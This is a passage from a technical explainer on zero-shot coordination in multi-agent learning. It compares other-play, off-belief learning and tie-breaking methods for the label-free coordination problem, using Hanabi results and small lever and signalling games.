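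### What other-play lets through

Hu and colleagues recorded 1,000 games for each of several models and counted which plays and discards followed each hint, to find out what conventions the agents had formed. Among the models trained with other-play on the base method, the one with the best cross-play score tended to use a colour hint to tell its partner to keep a card, or to add detail with a rank hint on the next turn. Its worst partner used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

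That convention is as arbitrary as any that self-play produces, since another team could use colour hints to mean "play your first card". But it treats all five colours alike, so a red or blue hint still refers to the fifth card after the two colours are swapped. The policy is therefore equivariant, and its other-play return equals its self-play return, so training doesn't discourage it. Other-play removes conventions that depend on *which* colour a player names, but not those in which naming any colour sends the same message.

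The choice between colours and ranks can cause the same trouble on a larger scale. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, trained five new other-play agents, which averaged 24.14 with their own partners and 21.77 with each other. Agents trained this way consistently used rank hints to tell a partner to play a card. The researchers then trained an agent that used colour hints instead, by giving it extra reward for them early in training. The other-play agents averaged 22.81 with a partner that hinted by rank and 4.05 with the one that hinted by colour. No permutation of the colours turns a rank into a colour, so other-play gives an agent no practice with a partner that hints by colour. The five agents seem to score well with each other in large part because this training setup happens to teach them all to hint by rank.

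Other-play also needs someone to supply the game's symmetries. In Hanabi this is easy, because the rules make the colours interchangeable. Benintendi and colleagues used mirror images of the grid in an apple-collecting game and swapped two ingredients in a cooking game. Symmetries are harder to find in games with less obvious structure. Treutlein and colleagues note that finding all the symmetries of a team game is, in general, as hard as deciding whether two networks of points and lines are identical except for the names of their points. Some later methods learn approximate symmetries instead.

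The list of relabellings determines which partners the agent prepares for. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues describe the two extremes. If the list contains only the relabelling that changes nothing, other-play is just self-play. If it contains every possible way of exchanging one policy for another, the agent has to prepare for partners who play terribly, and it learns the best reply to someone who acts at random. If the designer leaves out a real symmetry, the agents can base a private convention on the labels it exchanges. Adding a false symmetry, such as swapping the 1s and the 5s in Hanabi, makes them practise with partners who try to build the stacks in the wrong order.

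## How does off-belief learning avoid arbitrary conventions without being told the symmetries?

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it still allows any convention that treats all colours alike, such as "every colour hint means play your fifth card". Off-belief learning prevents both these conventions and those that depend on particular colours, without needing a list, by restricting what an agent may conclude from its partner's behaviour.

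Suppose your partner in Hanabi points out a green card in your hand. The rules guarantee that the card is green. You might also conclude that it is playable, but only if you think your partner prefers to hint playable cards. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu and colleagues call the first kind of information *grounded*. A *grounded policy* uses what an action reveals under the rules and infers nothing from the partner's choice of that action.

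Avoiding arbitrary conventions requires changing the training itself, not just calculating the grounded information and giving it to the agents as an extra input. Hu and colleagues point out that agents trained together with this input would still develop conventions, and the input would lose its original meaning.

### One assumption about the past, another about the future

Off-belief learning starts from a fixed *reference policy*, π₀, and computes a new policy, π₁. (The subscripts mark stages of the method, not players.) At every turn, the agent chooses as if π₀ had produced all earlier actions and π₁ will produce all later ones. The assumption about earlier actions is usually false, because the partner has been playing π₁ all along, but it is meant to stop the agent from reading private meanings into the partner's actions.

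Let τ be what one agent has seen and done so far, and let *h* be a full history of the game, including everything hidden from that agent. Many full histories may fit the same τ. The belief B<sub>π₀</sub>(τ) gives the probability of each one if everybody had followed π₀. The *counterfactual value* of the agent's position is then

V<sup>π₀→π₁</sup>(τ) = E<sub>h∼B<sub>π₀</sub>(τ)</sub> [ V<sup>π₁</sup>(h) ],

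where V<sup>π₁</sup>(h) is the expected reward from *h* onwards if everybody follows π₁. The value of a single action, Q<sup>π₀→π₁</sup>(a | τ), is the same kind of average, with the agent taking action *a* now and everybody following π₁ afterwards. The new policy turns these values into probabilities by the *softmax* rule:

π₁(a | τ) = exp(Q<sup>π₀→π₁</sup>(a | τ)/T) / Σ<sub>b</sub> exp(Q<sup>π₀→π₁</sup>(b | τ)/T).

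The *temperature* T controls how strongly the agent favours better actions. The agent nearly always takes the best action when T is close to zero, and chooses almost at random when T is large. At any temperature, it gives two equally good actions the same probability.

### Why separate runs reach the same policy

Hu and colleagues' first theorem is that for a given π₀ and any T above zero, there is exactly one π₁. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. At the last decision, an action's value depends only on the rules and on what π₀ implies about the hidden facts, so the softmax rule fixes its probability. Those probabilities then determine the values one turn earlier, and so on back to the start.

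In self-play, what a hint means depends on when the partner gives it, and when the partner should give it depends on how you will interpret it. Several conventions can satisfy both conditions, and chance decides which one a training run finds. Off-belief learning avoids this circularity by interpreting past actions as if they came from π₀, a policy that doesn't change during training.

Uniqueness also explains why nobody has to supply the symmetries. Suppose π₀ treats all five colours alike, as a random policy does. Swapping red and blue changes neither the game nor π₀, so the calculation must give the same π₁ as before. π₁ therefore respects every symmetry of the game that π₀ respects, including those the designers never noticed. But if π₀ gave red a special meaning, π₁ could inherit it.

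Two designers who agree on π₀ and T can therefore compute π₁ separately and do as well together as a pair trained jointly. A second theorem limits how much worse than π₀ the new policy can be:

J(π₁) ≥ J(π₀) − t<sub>max</sub>T/e,

where t<sub>max</sub> is the greatest number of turns in a game and e is about 2.718. Choosing by softmax costs at most T/e per turn compared with always taking the best action, so the possible loss vanishes as T approaches zero. When π₀ is random, this guarantee promises little, but it becomes more useful when π₀ is already a good policy.

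### What a random reference policy removes

Suppose your green card has a 30% chance of being playable, judging only by its colour and the cards you can see. If your partner would give a particular hint 60% of the time when the card is playable and 10% of the time when it isn't, getting that hint should raise your estimate to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.07), or 72%. If your partner would give the hint equally often in both cases, your estimate stays at 30%.

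This cancellation is the main step in proving Hu and colleagues' fourth theorem, that π₁ approaches an optimal grounded policy as T approaches zero if π₀ ignores private information. The reference policy π₀ may respond to public facts, such as the cards on the table, but not to anything that only some players can see. The resulting agents still give a hint when the facts in it will help, because they expect their partner to act sensibly on those facts.

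In Hanabi, a player who picks at random among the legal actions doesn't quite meet the theorem's condition. A hint must point out at least one card, so a hand with few colours and ranks allows fewer hints, and each is slightly more likely to be chosen. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) simulated partners who gave random legal hints. Cards played in those games failed 0.10 to 0.53 percentage points less often than expected from the hints' literal content, so random hints reveal only a little beyond that content.

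Other-play removes conventions that depend on labels, but its agents can still draw any inference from a partner's behaviour that survives relabelling. Off-belief learning with a random π₀ removes inferences from behaviour, whether or not they rest on labels. It rules out the convention "any colour hint means play your fifth card", but also the sensible guess that a partner who singles out one card early in the game probably wants you to play it.

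### The cat, the dog and the light bulb

Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a small game. Alice sees a pet, which is a cat or a dog with equal probability, and Bob can't see it. Alice can leave a light bulb off, turn it on, end the game for a reward of 1 point, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet. Bob then guesses the pet or drops out for a reward of 0.5 points. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses it 10.

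Using the bulb loses no points, so self-play agents learn to use it as a code and earn 10 points with their own partners. In some runs "on" means cat, and in others it means dog. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from ten runs, about half of the pairs had matching codes and earned 10 points, while the other half lost 10.

With a random π₀, Bob assumes that Alice would have turned on the bulb equally often for either pet. A guess is then worth (10 − 10)/2 = 0 on average, so he does better by dropping out for 0.5. Alice can work this out, so she expects 0.5 from using the bulb, 1 from ending the game, and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier, because Bob will guess correctly once he sees the pet. She removes the barrier, and every pair earns 5, whether or not the two agents trained together. A pair that had agreed on a meaning for the bulb could earn 10, because using it doesn't lose any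 points.

Ordinary level-k reasoning does worse here, although it also starts from a random player. A level-1 Alice expects Bob to act at random both before and after her move. Removing the barrier would lose her 5 points and gain nothing, because a random Bob doesn't use what he sees, so she ends the game for 1 point. Hu and colleagues tested a related method, cognitive hierarchies, in which each level prepares for a mixture of the levels below. The first level ended the game, and the higher levels adopted incompatible bulb codes without finding the barrier solution.

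Forkel and colleagues use versions of this game in which removing the barrier reduces the payoff by 3 or 8, and dropping out earns 1 for either player. They identify a symmetry that swaps cat and dog in what the players see and guess, but leaves the bulb unchanged. This symmetry turns one code into the other, so a code earns 0 on average under other-play, and other-play also favours removing the barrier.

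Their own method encourages agents to keep their actions unpredictable during training. The agents learn to remove the barrier when doing so costs 3, but not when it costs 8. At the settings that prevent bulb codes, Bob's guesses are too unreliable to justify the cost of 8, so Alice drops out. Off-belief learning with a low temperature should still remove the barrier, since a correct guess by Bob would then earn 10 − 8 = 2, more than the 1 earned by dropping out.

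### Adding conventions back one level at a time

Refusing to interpret a partner's behaviour wastes much information. Off-belief learning can recover some of it by repeating the calculation. The grounded policy is level 1. Using level 1 as the new π₀ gives level 2, using level 2 gives level 3, and so on. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as those of a competent partner who shares useful facts. For example, if that partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent can conclude that the partner probably knows a reason not to make it.

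Each level still assumes that its partner will play well from now on, so level 1 already plays well. In turn-based games where everyone sees everything, it plays optimally. To play optimally in those games, cognitive hierarchies generally need as many levels as the game has moves.

A third theorem shows that if repeating the calculation eventually stops changing the policy, no player could gain more than t<sub>max</sub>T/e by being the only one to switch to another policy. It doesn't guarantee that the policy will stop changing, and errors can build up from level to level. In the cat-and-dog game, separate runs began to diverge at higher levels. Hu and colleagues explain that estimates are noisy for situations that seldom occur in training, and later levels amplify the noise. They suggest a higher temperature as one possible remedy.

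### Training the method on Hanabi

Hu and colleagues trained a second network to supply the beliefs, because a large game has too many histories to calculate them exactly. The network learns from games played by π₀ to predict a player's hidden hand, one card at a time, from what that player has seen. Playing π₀ up to some turn and π₁ afterwards would be simpler, but π₀ plays randomly and seldom reaches the positions that a good player needs to practise.

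The agents then play with π₁. At each turn, the program draws a possible hand from the belief network and puts it into an imagined copy of the game. It judges the agent's action by how that action and the partner's reply turn out in the copy, while the real game continues separately. If the partner has started to use a hint as a code, the agent's real hand will fit the code but the imagined hand will not, so the agent gains nothing by learning the code.

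Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021) object in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that off-belief learning requires access to the game's simulator during training. A designer who can only watch games as they unfold can't set up the imagined ones it needs. They found that level-k reasoning works much better in Hanabi if all the levels train at the same time, and that it then matches or beats off-belief learning on some measures without needing the simulator. Off-belief learning therefore replaces other-play's need for a list of symmetries with a need for a simulator, which is easy to provide for a card game but harder for a task in the physical world.

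The table gives Hu and colleagues' 2021 results for two players, with five training runs of each method. The last two columns show how the agents did with the two partners described earlier, one that hints by rank and one that hints by colour.

| Method | Own partner | Agents from other runs | Rank-hinting partner | Colour-hinting partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
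| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

Teams of level 1 agents scored almost 21 points out of 25 using grounded information alone. The agents already knew the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. For another 28%, they knew only the rank, but inspection showed that the card was safe to play whatever its colour.

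Level 4 of off-belief learning scores almost as high as other-play when paired with its own partners, and 2 points higher when paired with partners from other training runs. In theory, off-belief learning should score the same in both pairings, but the gap grows from 0.07 at level 1 to 0.34 at level 4, which fits the explanation that noise accumulates from level to level.

These scores are now out of date. Forkel and colleagues' own version of off-belief learning averaged 24.30 across runs at level 6, while their simpler method averaged 24.45. Each off-belief learning run also took more than 240 hours, compared with more than 40 for the simpler method. However, Dizdarević and colleagues found that level 4 off-belief learning was the best of the methods without human data when paired with bots that imitate people.

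### What the higher levels learn

Scores with the rank-hinting partner fall after level 2, while scores with the colour-hinting partner keep rising. Two papers from 2026 help explain this by measuring how much the agents read into hints. Before each card is played, Fukushima and colleagues calculate the probability that it will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The *convention gap* is this predicted failure rate minus the actual one. If a player regularly succeeds with cards that this calculation rates as risky, the partner's choice of hints must have carried extra information.

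The gap between predicted and actual failure rates was 1.57 percentage points at level 1, 12.40 at level 2 and 21.68 at level 5. Level-5 agents played cards with an average predicted failure rate of 24.1%, but only 2.4% of them failed. The small gap at level 1 could arise without the agents interpreting hints, because a partner who tends to hint playable cards produces a gap even if the receiver doesn't know why the hints are reliable.

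Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, found that about three quarters of level 5's gap comes from cards that an agent plays immediately after a colour hint. These plays were predicted to fail 41.1% of the time but failed only 0.8% of the time. The agents have come to treat a colour hint as an instruction to play the card. Blocking these immediate plays lowered the score by about 2 points, and many of the plays reappeared a turn later. Forbidding agents to play any card they knew only by its colour hints lowered the score by almost 6 points.

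So the higher levels do have a convention, and a partner who uses rank hints for the same purpose doesn't share it. The starting policy determines this convention, whereas in self-play chance does. Agents trained by the same method from the same starting policy will tend to agree on it, but other partners may not.

Level 1 has the opposite problem. When it plays its newest card and no hint has touched that card, the play fails 13.9 percentage points more often than the literal calculation predicts. This is probably because a helpful partner would have pointed out the card if it were playable, and level 1 can't learn anything from the partner's silence. Such plays are only 2% of the total, but they show that a false belief about the past can lead to mistakes even when the partner is a copy of oneself.

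The hierarchy also misses some conventions. Experienced players on hanab.live use the finesse, in which a player gives a hint about one card to get their partner to play another. Fukushima and Puphal examined 193 human plays in which somebody played an unhinted card straight after a colour hint to a different one. Only 5.7% of these plays failed, compared with a predicted 69.6%. Level 5 of the hierarchy hardly ever attempts such a play.

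Fukushima and Puphal suggest that beliefs built on a fixed reference policy may be unable to express a hint of this kind. This could happen because level 1 never uses a hint about one card to mean another, so level 2 would not learn that meaning, and neither would level 3. They didn't test this conjecture by training agents from a different reference policy. The human players also came from a community that teaches the technique, so their play is a poor test of what strangers could work out for themselves.

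### When both players choose at once

The uniqueness theorem covers only games in which players take turns. If two players choose at the same moment and the game then ends, there are no past actions to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues solve this by putting the choices in an artificial order. One player moves first, and the other moves second without seeing the first move. The second player assumes the first player followed π₀, and the first player plans for a second player who follows π₁.

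The order can affect the result. For example, in a small made-up game, Ann chooses top or bottom while Ben chooses left or right, and both receive the amount shown.

| | Ben: left | Ben: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: top** | 6 | 0 |
| **Ann: bottom** | 4 | 5 |

Suppose π₀ is random, T is close to zero and Ben moves second. Left is worth 5 to him on average and right is worth 2.5, so he goes left. Ann expects this and chooses top, and they earn 6. If Ann moves second instead, bottom is worth 4.5 to her and top is worth 3. She chooses bottom, Ben goes right, and they earn 5. If two designers pick different orders, one's Ann could choose top while the other's Ben goes right, and the players would earn nothing. The designers therefore also have to agree on the order beforehand.

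In the lever game, no order works. The second player assumes that the first has pulled each of the ten levers with probability 1/10, so a lever that pays 1 has an expected value of 0.1 and the lever that pays 0.9 has an expected value of 0.09. At a temperature well below this difference of 0.01, the second player divides its choices evenly among the nine levers that pay 1 and almost never pulls the tenth. The first player expects this, so each of the nine is worth 1/9 to it and the tenth is worth almost nothing, and it spreads its choices in the same way. The two players match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average, whereas other-play earns 0.9.

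Raising the temperature doesn't help, because the second player is still never more likely to pull the 0.9 lever than the others. Higher levels don't help either, because the reference policy at level 2 already avoids the 0.9 lever, which gives that lever an even lower expected payoff. Starting from a π₀ that always pulls the 0.9 lever would work, but a designer who knew to choose that π₀ would already have solved the problem.

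Muglich and colleagues, in *Expected Return Symmetries*, report a similar failure in the two-round game with three equal levers. Other-play agents use what happened in the first round to agree on a lever for the second, and average 4/3. Turn-based off-belief learning leaves both players choosing at random, so they would match a third of the time in each round and average 2/3. They can see each other's first choices, but whoever moves second in the second round still assumes that the partner's new choice is random, so the first choices don't help them coordinate.

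Other-play also fails in the five-card game that Benintendi and colleagues use, where nothing distinguishes one card from the others. In the ten-lever game, the 0.9 lever has a unique payoff, but to use that fact a player has to infer that their partner will notice it too and will have pulled that lever. Off-belief learning excludes this inference about the partner's behaviour, along with the arbitrary ones.

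## Is ignoring labels enough to make independent agents agree?

Two agents can both ignore labels and still disagree. For example, one Hanabi player might use any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card" while another takes it to mean "play your first card". Hu and colleagues argued that designers without common labels can do no better than other-play, but they did not define that situation exactly. Treutlein and colleagues formalised it as a game between designers and found that the argument fails when other-play has several equally good but incompatible solutions.

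### The label-free coordination game

The game needs a precise sense in which two problems are the same except for their labels. An *isomorphism* f from a problem D to a problem E pairs every agent, state, action and observation in D with one in E, leaving none out. For all states s and s′ and all joint actions a, it must satisfy

P<sub>E</sub>(f(s′) | f(s), f(a)) = P<sub>D</sub>(s′ | s, a) and R<sub>E</sub>(f(s), f(a)) = R<sub>D</sub>(s, a).

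Observations and starting states must also be as likely in E as their counterparts in D, and both problems must last the same number of steps. A symmetry is an isomorphism from a problem to itself, and here it may also swap the players.

For example, suppose two players each have levers 1 and 2, and each player earns 1 if they pull levers with the same number and loses 1 if they don't. Another designer might number the second player's levers the other way round. Then the players earn 1 by pulling levers with different numbers. Every reward in the table has the opposite sign, but the problem is the same.

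An isomorphism f also maps a policy π for D to a policy f(π) for E, just as a symmetry turns one policy into another. f(π) does in E what π does in D. If f swaps the players, each player takes over its counterpart's part of the policy. The expected return of f(π) in E is the same as that of π in D.

In the *label-free coordination game*, the players are the designers and their strategies are learning algorithms. With two designers, it goes as follows:

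1. Each designer independently receives a random copy of the true problem D. The states, actions and observations in a copy have numbers starting from 1, in a random order.
2. Each designer runs a learning algorithm σ, which takes a problem and returns a joint policy. The algorithm may involve chance, so it can return different policies on different runs.
3. A random isomorphism carries each policy back to D. The first designer's policy supplies the first player and the second designer's policy supplies the second.

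If the designers use σ₁ and σ₂ and obtain policies π and ρ, their shared payoff is

U(σ₁, σ₂) = E [ J( f₁(π)¹, f₂(ρ)² ) ],

where f₁ and f₂ are the isomorphisms back to D and the average covers the random copies, the training runs and the choice of isomorphisms. The *label-free coordination problem* is to find the single algorithm σ that makes U(σ, σ) as large as possible. Since nobody knows in advance which problem will come up, the general version averages this payoff over a whole collection of problems.

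Carrying a policy back by a random isomorphism has the same effect as applying a random symmetry of D to it. Two policies therefore always earn the same return if they become identical once each player's part is averaged over all symmetries. Treutlein and colleagues call such policies *equivalent*. For example, "always pull lever 1" and "always pull lever 2" are equivalent. If both designers train equivalent policies, they earn exactly the other-play return of those policies. But they can fail to coordinate when other-play has best policies that are not equivalent.

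### Two levers and two rounds

The simplest case is the *two-stage lever game*, in which two players each pull one of two levers over two rounds. In each round they earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 otherwise. Before the second round, each player sees what the other pulled.

At first, players who ignore labels cannot tell the levers apart, so they choose at random and match half the time. After a match they can tell them apart, because both have pulled one lever and not the other. If both then repeat their choice or both switch, they are certain to match again.

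After a mismatch, the history doesn't help. Each player has pulled one of the levers, and the players are interchangeable, so nothing determines which of them should give way. If each repeats with probability p, they match when exactly one of them switches. Their average reward in the second round is

2p(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² = −(1 − 2p)²,

which is at most 0, when p is one half.

A pair that repeats after a match therefore earns ½(1 + 1) + ½(−1 + 0) = 0.5 on average, and so does a pair that switches. Both policies are optimal under other-play. But a repeater and a switcher always fail in the second round after matching in the first, so they earn ½(1 − 1) + ½(−1 + 0) = −0.5 on average. Random relabelling can't expose this problem during training because each agent's relabelling lasts for both rounds, so a player who repeats under one set of labels also repeats under any other.

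Suppose an algorithm learns to repeat with probability α and to switch otherwise. Two designers who both use it earn

U = ½(2α − 1)².

Independent agents earn 0.5 if the algorithm always learns to repeat, 0.18 if it does so 80% of the time, and 0 if it does so half the time. All three versions of the algorithm maximise the other-play objective equally well, so maximising it is not enough to make independent agents agree.

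This contradicts Hu and colleagues' conclusion that other-play is the meta-equilibrium with the highest payoff. If both designers use an algorithm that learns to repeat 80% of the time, they aren't in a meta-equilibrium, because either could switch alone to always repeating and get 0.3 instead of 0.18. If both algorithms repeat exactly 50% of the time, neither designer can gain by changing alone, since the partner's second choice after a match is in effect random. But the payoff in that equilibrium is 0, compared with 0.5 in one where both always repeat.

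Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this kind of tie may explain why Hu and colleagues' basic other-play agents scored about 8 points lower in Hanabi with strangers than with their own partners. Different agents gave colour hints different meanings, which fits this explanation. However, Treutlein and colleagues tested only small lever games. An auxiliary task greatly improved Hu and colleagues' results, but it may have done so either by removing ties or by making training more reliable.

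### Other-play with tie-breaking

Designers might try to solve this by agreeing on a random seed, so that the same code always produces the same policy. This works only if they train on identical copies of the problem, including its labels. Relabelling the problem changes the numbers that go into training, which probably has much the same effect as changing the seed. One designer's agent could then learn to repeat while the other's learned to switch.

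Treutlein and colleagues instead add a *tie-breaking function*, which gives each policy in each problem a score from 0 to 1. Every designer finds the best policies under other-play and keeps the one with the highest score. The function must satisfy three conditions:

- Some policy must have the highest score among the best other-play policies.
- Two policies for the same problem may have the same score only if they are equivalent, so there can't be a tie between policies that clash.
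- A policy must keep its score when an isomorphism carries it to another copy of the problem, so that designers with different labels make the same choice.

One possible function gives a higher score to policies in which a player's actions are more closely correlated between rounds, which would select "repeat" in the two-stage game. Another gives the highest score to the policy that training produces most often.

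With any such function, the method solves the label-free coordination problem. It earns the highest possible other-play return, 0.5 in the two-stage game, and no algorithm that both designers use can earn more. An algorithm might produce many policies from the copies a designer might receive, and together these policies form a mixture when translated back to D. Every symmetry leaves this mixture unchanged, so it earns the same in ordinary play as under other-play, and this can't exceed the best other-play return. Tie-breaking reaches that limit because both designers choose equivalent policies whatever copies they receive.

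The method is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither designer can do better by switching algorithms alone. If one could, both designers could switch to that other algorithm with some small probability ε. Each designer's chance of switching would raise the average payoff by about ε times the gain. Both would switch with probability only ε², too rarely to cancel the improvement. The pair would then earn more than the best shared algorithm allows, which is impossible.

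### Scoring policies with a random network

A rule about repeated actions may not help in other problems, so Treutlein and colleagues also built a general tie-breaking function. It uses an untrained neural network with random weights. The designers share the seed that generates these weights, so they all use the same network. The network turns a record of an episode into a number, much as a hash function turns a file into a short code. A policy's score is the average of these numbers over many episodes.

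This works without common labels only if the record contains no labels, so the program replaces each label with a number showing when it first appeared. A player who pulls lever 2 twice gets the record 0, 0, and so does one who pulls lever 1 twice. Pulling lever 2 and then lever 1 becomes 0, 1. The program also applies random symmetries to the policy and averages over the possible orders of the players. Sharing a seed fails for training, but it works here because designers with different labels give the network the same records.

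In the two-stage game, the two policies differ only after a first-round match, so which one wins depends on whether the random network returns a higher number for a pair that repeats or for one that switches.

Treutlein and colleagues prove that a slightly different version, in which the random numbers also depend on the problem's description, meets the three conditions with probability 1. The proof assumes a limited number of non-equivalent best policies and a technical condition. They used the simpler version in their experiments and left open how widely it works.

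They tested it on the two-stage game and on the *asymmetric lever game*, which has three levers and three rounds. In the first two rounds, levers 1 and 2 work as before, and any choice of lever 3 loses 1. In the third round, only the first player's choice matters, and the team earns 1 if that player pulls lever 3. This round makes the players distinguishable, so a policy can specify which one switches levers after a mismatch. The players then always match in the second round, and the best average total is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

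For each game, the researchers trained 320 policies with other-play and divided them into ten sets of 32, each representing one designer. They let each designer choose from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 candidates and paired the chosen policies with those of the other designers. The table gives the average scores over 20 random networks.

| Candidates per designer | Two-stage game | Asymmetric game |
|---|---|---|
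| 1 (other-play alone) | −0.03 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 1.96 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 1.97 |
| Best possible | 0.50 | 2.00 |

In the two-stage game, 163 of the 320 policies were of one type and 157 of the other, so training alone was about equally likely to produce either type. With two candidates, a designer has about a 75% chance of having at least one of the type the network prefers. Putting α = 0.75 into the formula gives 0.125, close to the 0.14 in the table. With eight candidates, a designer almost always has both types to choose from.

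The asymmetric game needs more candidates because it has four types of policy, and the rarest made up only 16% of the total. If the network ranks that type highest, a designer with eight candidates will have none of that type about a quarter of the time.

These results confirm that the method works as the theory predicts, but they are not a test with independent designers, because all the policies came from the same code. The researchers also trained the policies on the same copy of each game and applied random symmetries afterwards. This procedure matches the formal payoff only if the labels don't affect which policies training produces.

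### Why an optimal method can be unsatisfactory

Only 4 of the 20 random networks led designers to repeat after a successful match, while the other 16 led every designer to switch. Treutlein and colleagues regard repeating as the more reasonable policy, but both policies earn 0.5 in the formal game as long as everyone uses the same network.

"A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination" concludes that the label-free coordination problem fails to capture the aim of zero-shot coordination. Zero-shot coordination was meant to stop agents from relying on arbitrary conventions, yet an optimal solution to the label-free problem can rely on an arbitrary tie-break. The formal game only stops designers from sharing labels, so they can still agree on every other detail of their algorithm, including the weights of a random network.

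If two designers agreed to use random networks but each generated their own, they would lose most of the benefit. With 4 networks in 20 tending to repeat, the designers would make the same choice 68% of the time and earn about 0.18.

An arbitrary tie-break can still be useful in practice. If a central authority can recommend one tie-breaking function to all designers, they can apply it to many problems without training their agents together or agreeing on labels for each problem. Their agents would still be relying on an arbitrary convention, which would not help with a partner whose designer had never heard of it.

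In the asymmetric game, every best other-play policy has one particular player switch after a first-round mismatch. The first player's extra task distinguishes the players but gives no reason to pick either one to switch. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to choose at random, as in the two-stage game, but that earns 1.5 in total instead of 2. Other-play therefore never finds such a policy, and a tie-breaking function can't select it because it only chooses among the policies that other-play finds. Choosing at random in this game can't be part of an optimal solution to the formal problem either, because it scores too low.

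Average payoffs alone don't justify this preference. Suppose each designer independently appoints the second player with probability b and the first player otherwise. After a mismatch, their agents earn (2b − 1)² on average in the second round, which is at least the 0 that random choice earns. Random choice does have the advantage of avoiding the worst pairings, in which both agents move or both stay put every time. The stronger objection to appointing a player is that it improves the average only if designers tend to favour the same player, and they have no reason to do so in this game.

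Training most often produced policies in which the second player repeated after a match and switched after a mismatch. These made up 44% of the total, and 60% of all policies included the switch after a mismatch. The designers could break the tie by choosing the type that training produces most often. That is less arbitrary than using a random network, but the most common policy might reflect the training code more than the game, so designers who write their own code might not all find the same one.

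### Using history in place of labels

Economists had studied players without common labels decades earlier. In the repeated games that Haller and Crawford analysed, uncertainty about the partner limits how closely the players can coordinate their choices. For example, both players can plan to choose between two levers at random, but they can't plan to choose the same lever until something distinguishes the levers.

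*Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge* (Blume and Gneezy, 2010) describes an experiment that shows the limits. Two players each see a disc with five equal sectors and earn a prize if they choose the same one. Two sectors are black and three are white, and in one version a single white sector lies between the black ones. Each player sees the disc at a random rotation and perhaps from the back, so "the black sector clockwise from the single white one" may mean a different sector to each player. Following Haller and Crawford, Blume and Gneezy call a strategy *attainable* if it doesn't rely on distinctions the players don't share. The best attainable strategy is to choose the white sector between the two black ones, which guarantees a match, while players who choose a black sector at random match half the time.

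Even this solution requires the players to notice the same thing. Blume and Gneezy found that some people failed to coordinate when playing against themselves, and that people chose differently when they had a partner. If the partner might see only black and white sectors, someone who has noticed the special sector may do better to choose a black one. Suppose a fraction h of partners choose the special sector and the rest choose at random between the two black ones. Choosing the special sector then matches the partner's choice with probability h, and choosing a black one matches with probability (1 − h)/2, so the special sector is better only if h is more than one third.

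In a repeated game, the players' own choices create such differences. After two players pull the same lever out of ten, both can identify it as "the one we pulled", whatever name each has for it. How much this helps depends on the number of levers. The table covers two rounds with equally good levers and interchangeable players, and its last column assumes both players break ties the same way.

| Levers | Best choice after a match | Best choice after a mismatch | Average matches in two rounds |
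|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Repeat or switch (a tie) | Either lever, at random | 1.25 |
| 3 | Repeat | The unused lever | 1.33 |
| 4 | Repeat | One of the two pulled, or one of the two unused, at random (a tie) | 0.88 |
| 10 | Repeat | One of the two pulled, at random | 0.65 |

With three levers, other-play needs no tie-breaking, because one lever always stands out after the first round. If the players matched, it is the lever they both pulled. Otherwise, it is the lever neither pulled. Compared with two levers, the players are less likely to match in the first round but match more often on average. With four levers, ties return after a mismatch, because a player who chooses between the two pulled levers can never match one who chooses between the two unused ones.

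Muglich and colleagues give the value of the three-lever game as 4/3. They describe the reward as +1 for a match and −1 otherwise, but their formula uses 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The published value follows from the formula, which gives 1/3 for the first round and 1 for the second. With a penalty of 1 for a mismatch, the first round would be worth −1/3 and the total would be 2/3. The best policy is the same under both conventions.

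Haller and Crawford found that in some of their examples, players should sometimes begin with a *dominated* strategy, one that never gives a higher payoff than some alternative, because this may create a useful precedent. Suppose nine levers give a payoff of 1 for a match, a tenth always gives 0, and the players have many rounds ahead of them. If they start with one of the nine at random, and after a mismatch choose between the two they pulled until they match, they will go about 1.8 rounds without a match on average. If each instead starts with the worthless lever a third of the time, one player may pull it while the other pulls one of the nine. Only one of the nine has then been pulled, so both players can choose it in the next round. If both pull the worthless lever, they start again. This lowers the average to about 1.5 rounds.

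The games with two and four levers show that history doesn't always produce a single answer. Goyal and Janssen, who examined how far learning by perfectly rational players can ensure coordination, object to Haller and Crawford's approach because the best learning rule is generally not unique, so the players must already share a convention for choosing one. Other-play has the same problem when it has several best policies.

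Treating more options as interchangeable doesn't solve the problem. In 1988, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a general method for selecting one equilibrium in a game, and required that its answer not depend on labels. Their framework treats each player as a separate decision-maker after every possible history, so it allows the second-round levers to be relabelled without relabelling the first-round levers. The lever both players pulled in the first round then has no special status in the second.

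Treutlein and colleagues show that in the ten-lever game, a solution that respects all these relabellings must choose at random in both rounds, so it averages 0.2 matches instead of 0.65. They describe the problem as finding the right set of symmetries. Harsanyi and Selten's framework includes so many that players can't use a helpful history, while other-play includes too few to rule out incompatible ways of using it.

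### A revised problem

Treutlein and colleagues propose a different version of zero-shot coordination, in which designers may share high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but not code, parameters or random seeds. Each designer writes their own program and trains an agent on a randomly chosen problem. A successful method must therefore rely on principles that independent designers would all apply in the same way. For example, the designers could probably agree to use other-play, but they could not agree to use the network generated by seed 7.

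They acknowledge that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and they don't define it formally. A rule such as "prefer policies whose actions are correlated" is short enough to count as an idea, but designers could measure correlation in different ways.

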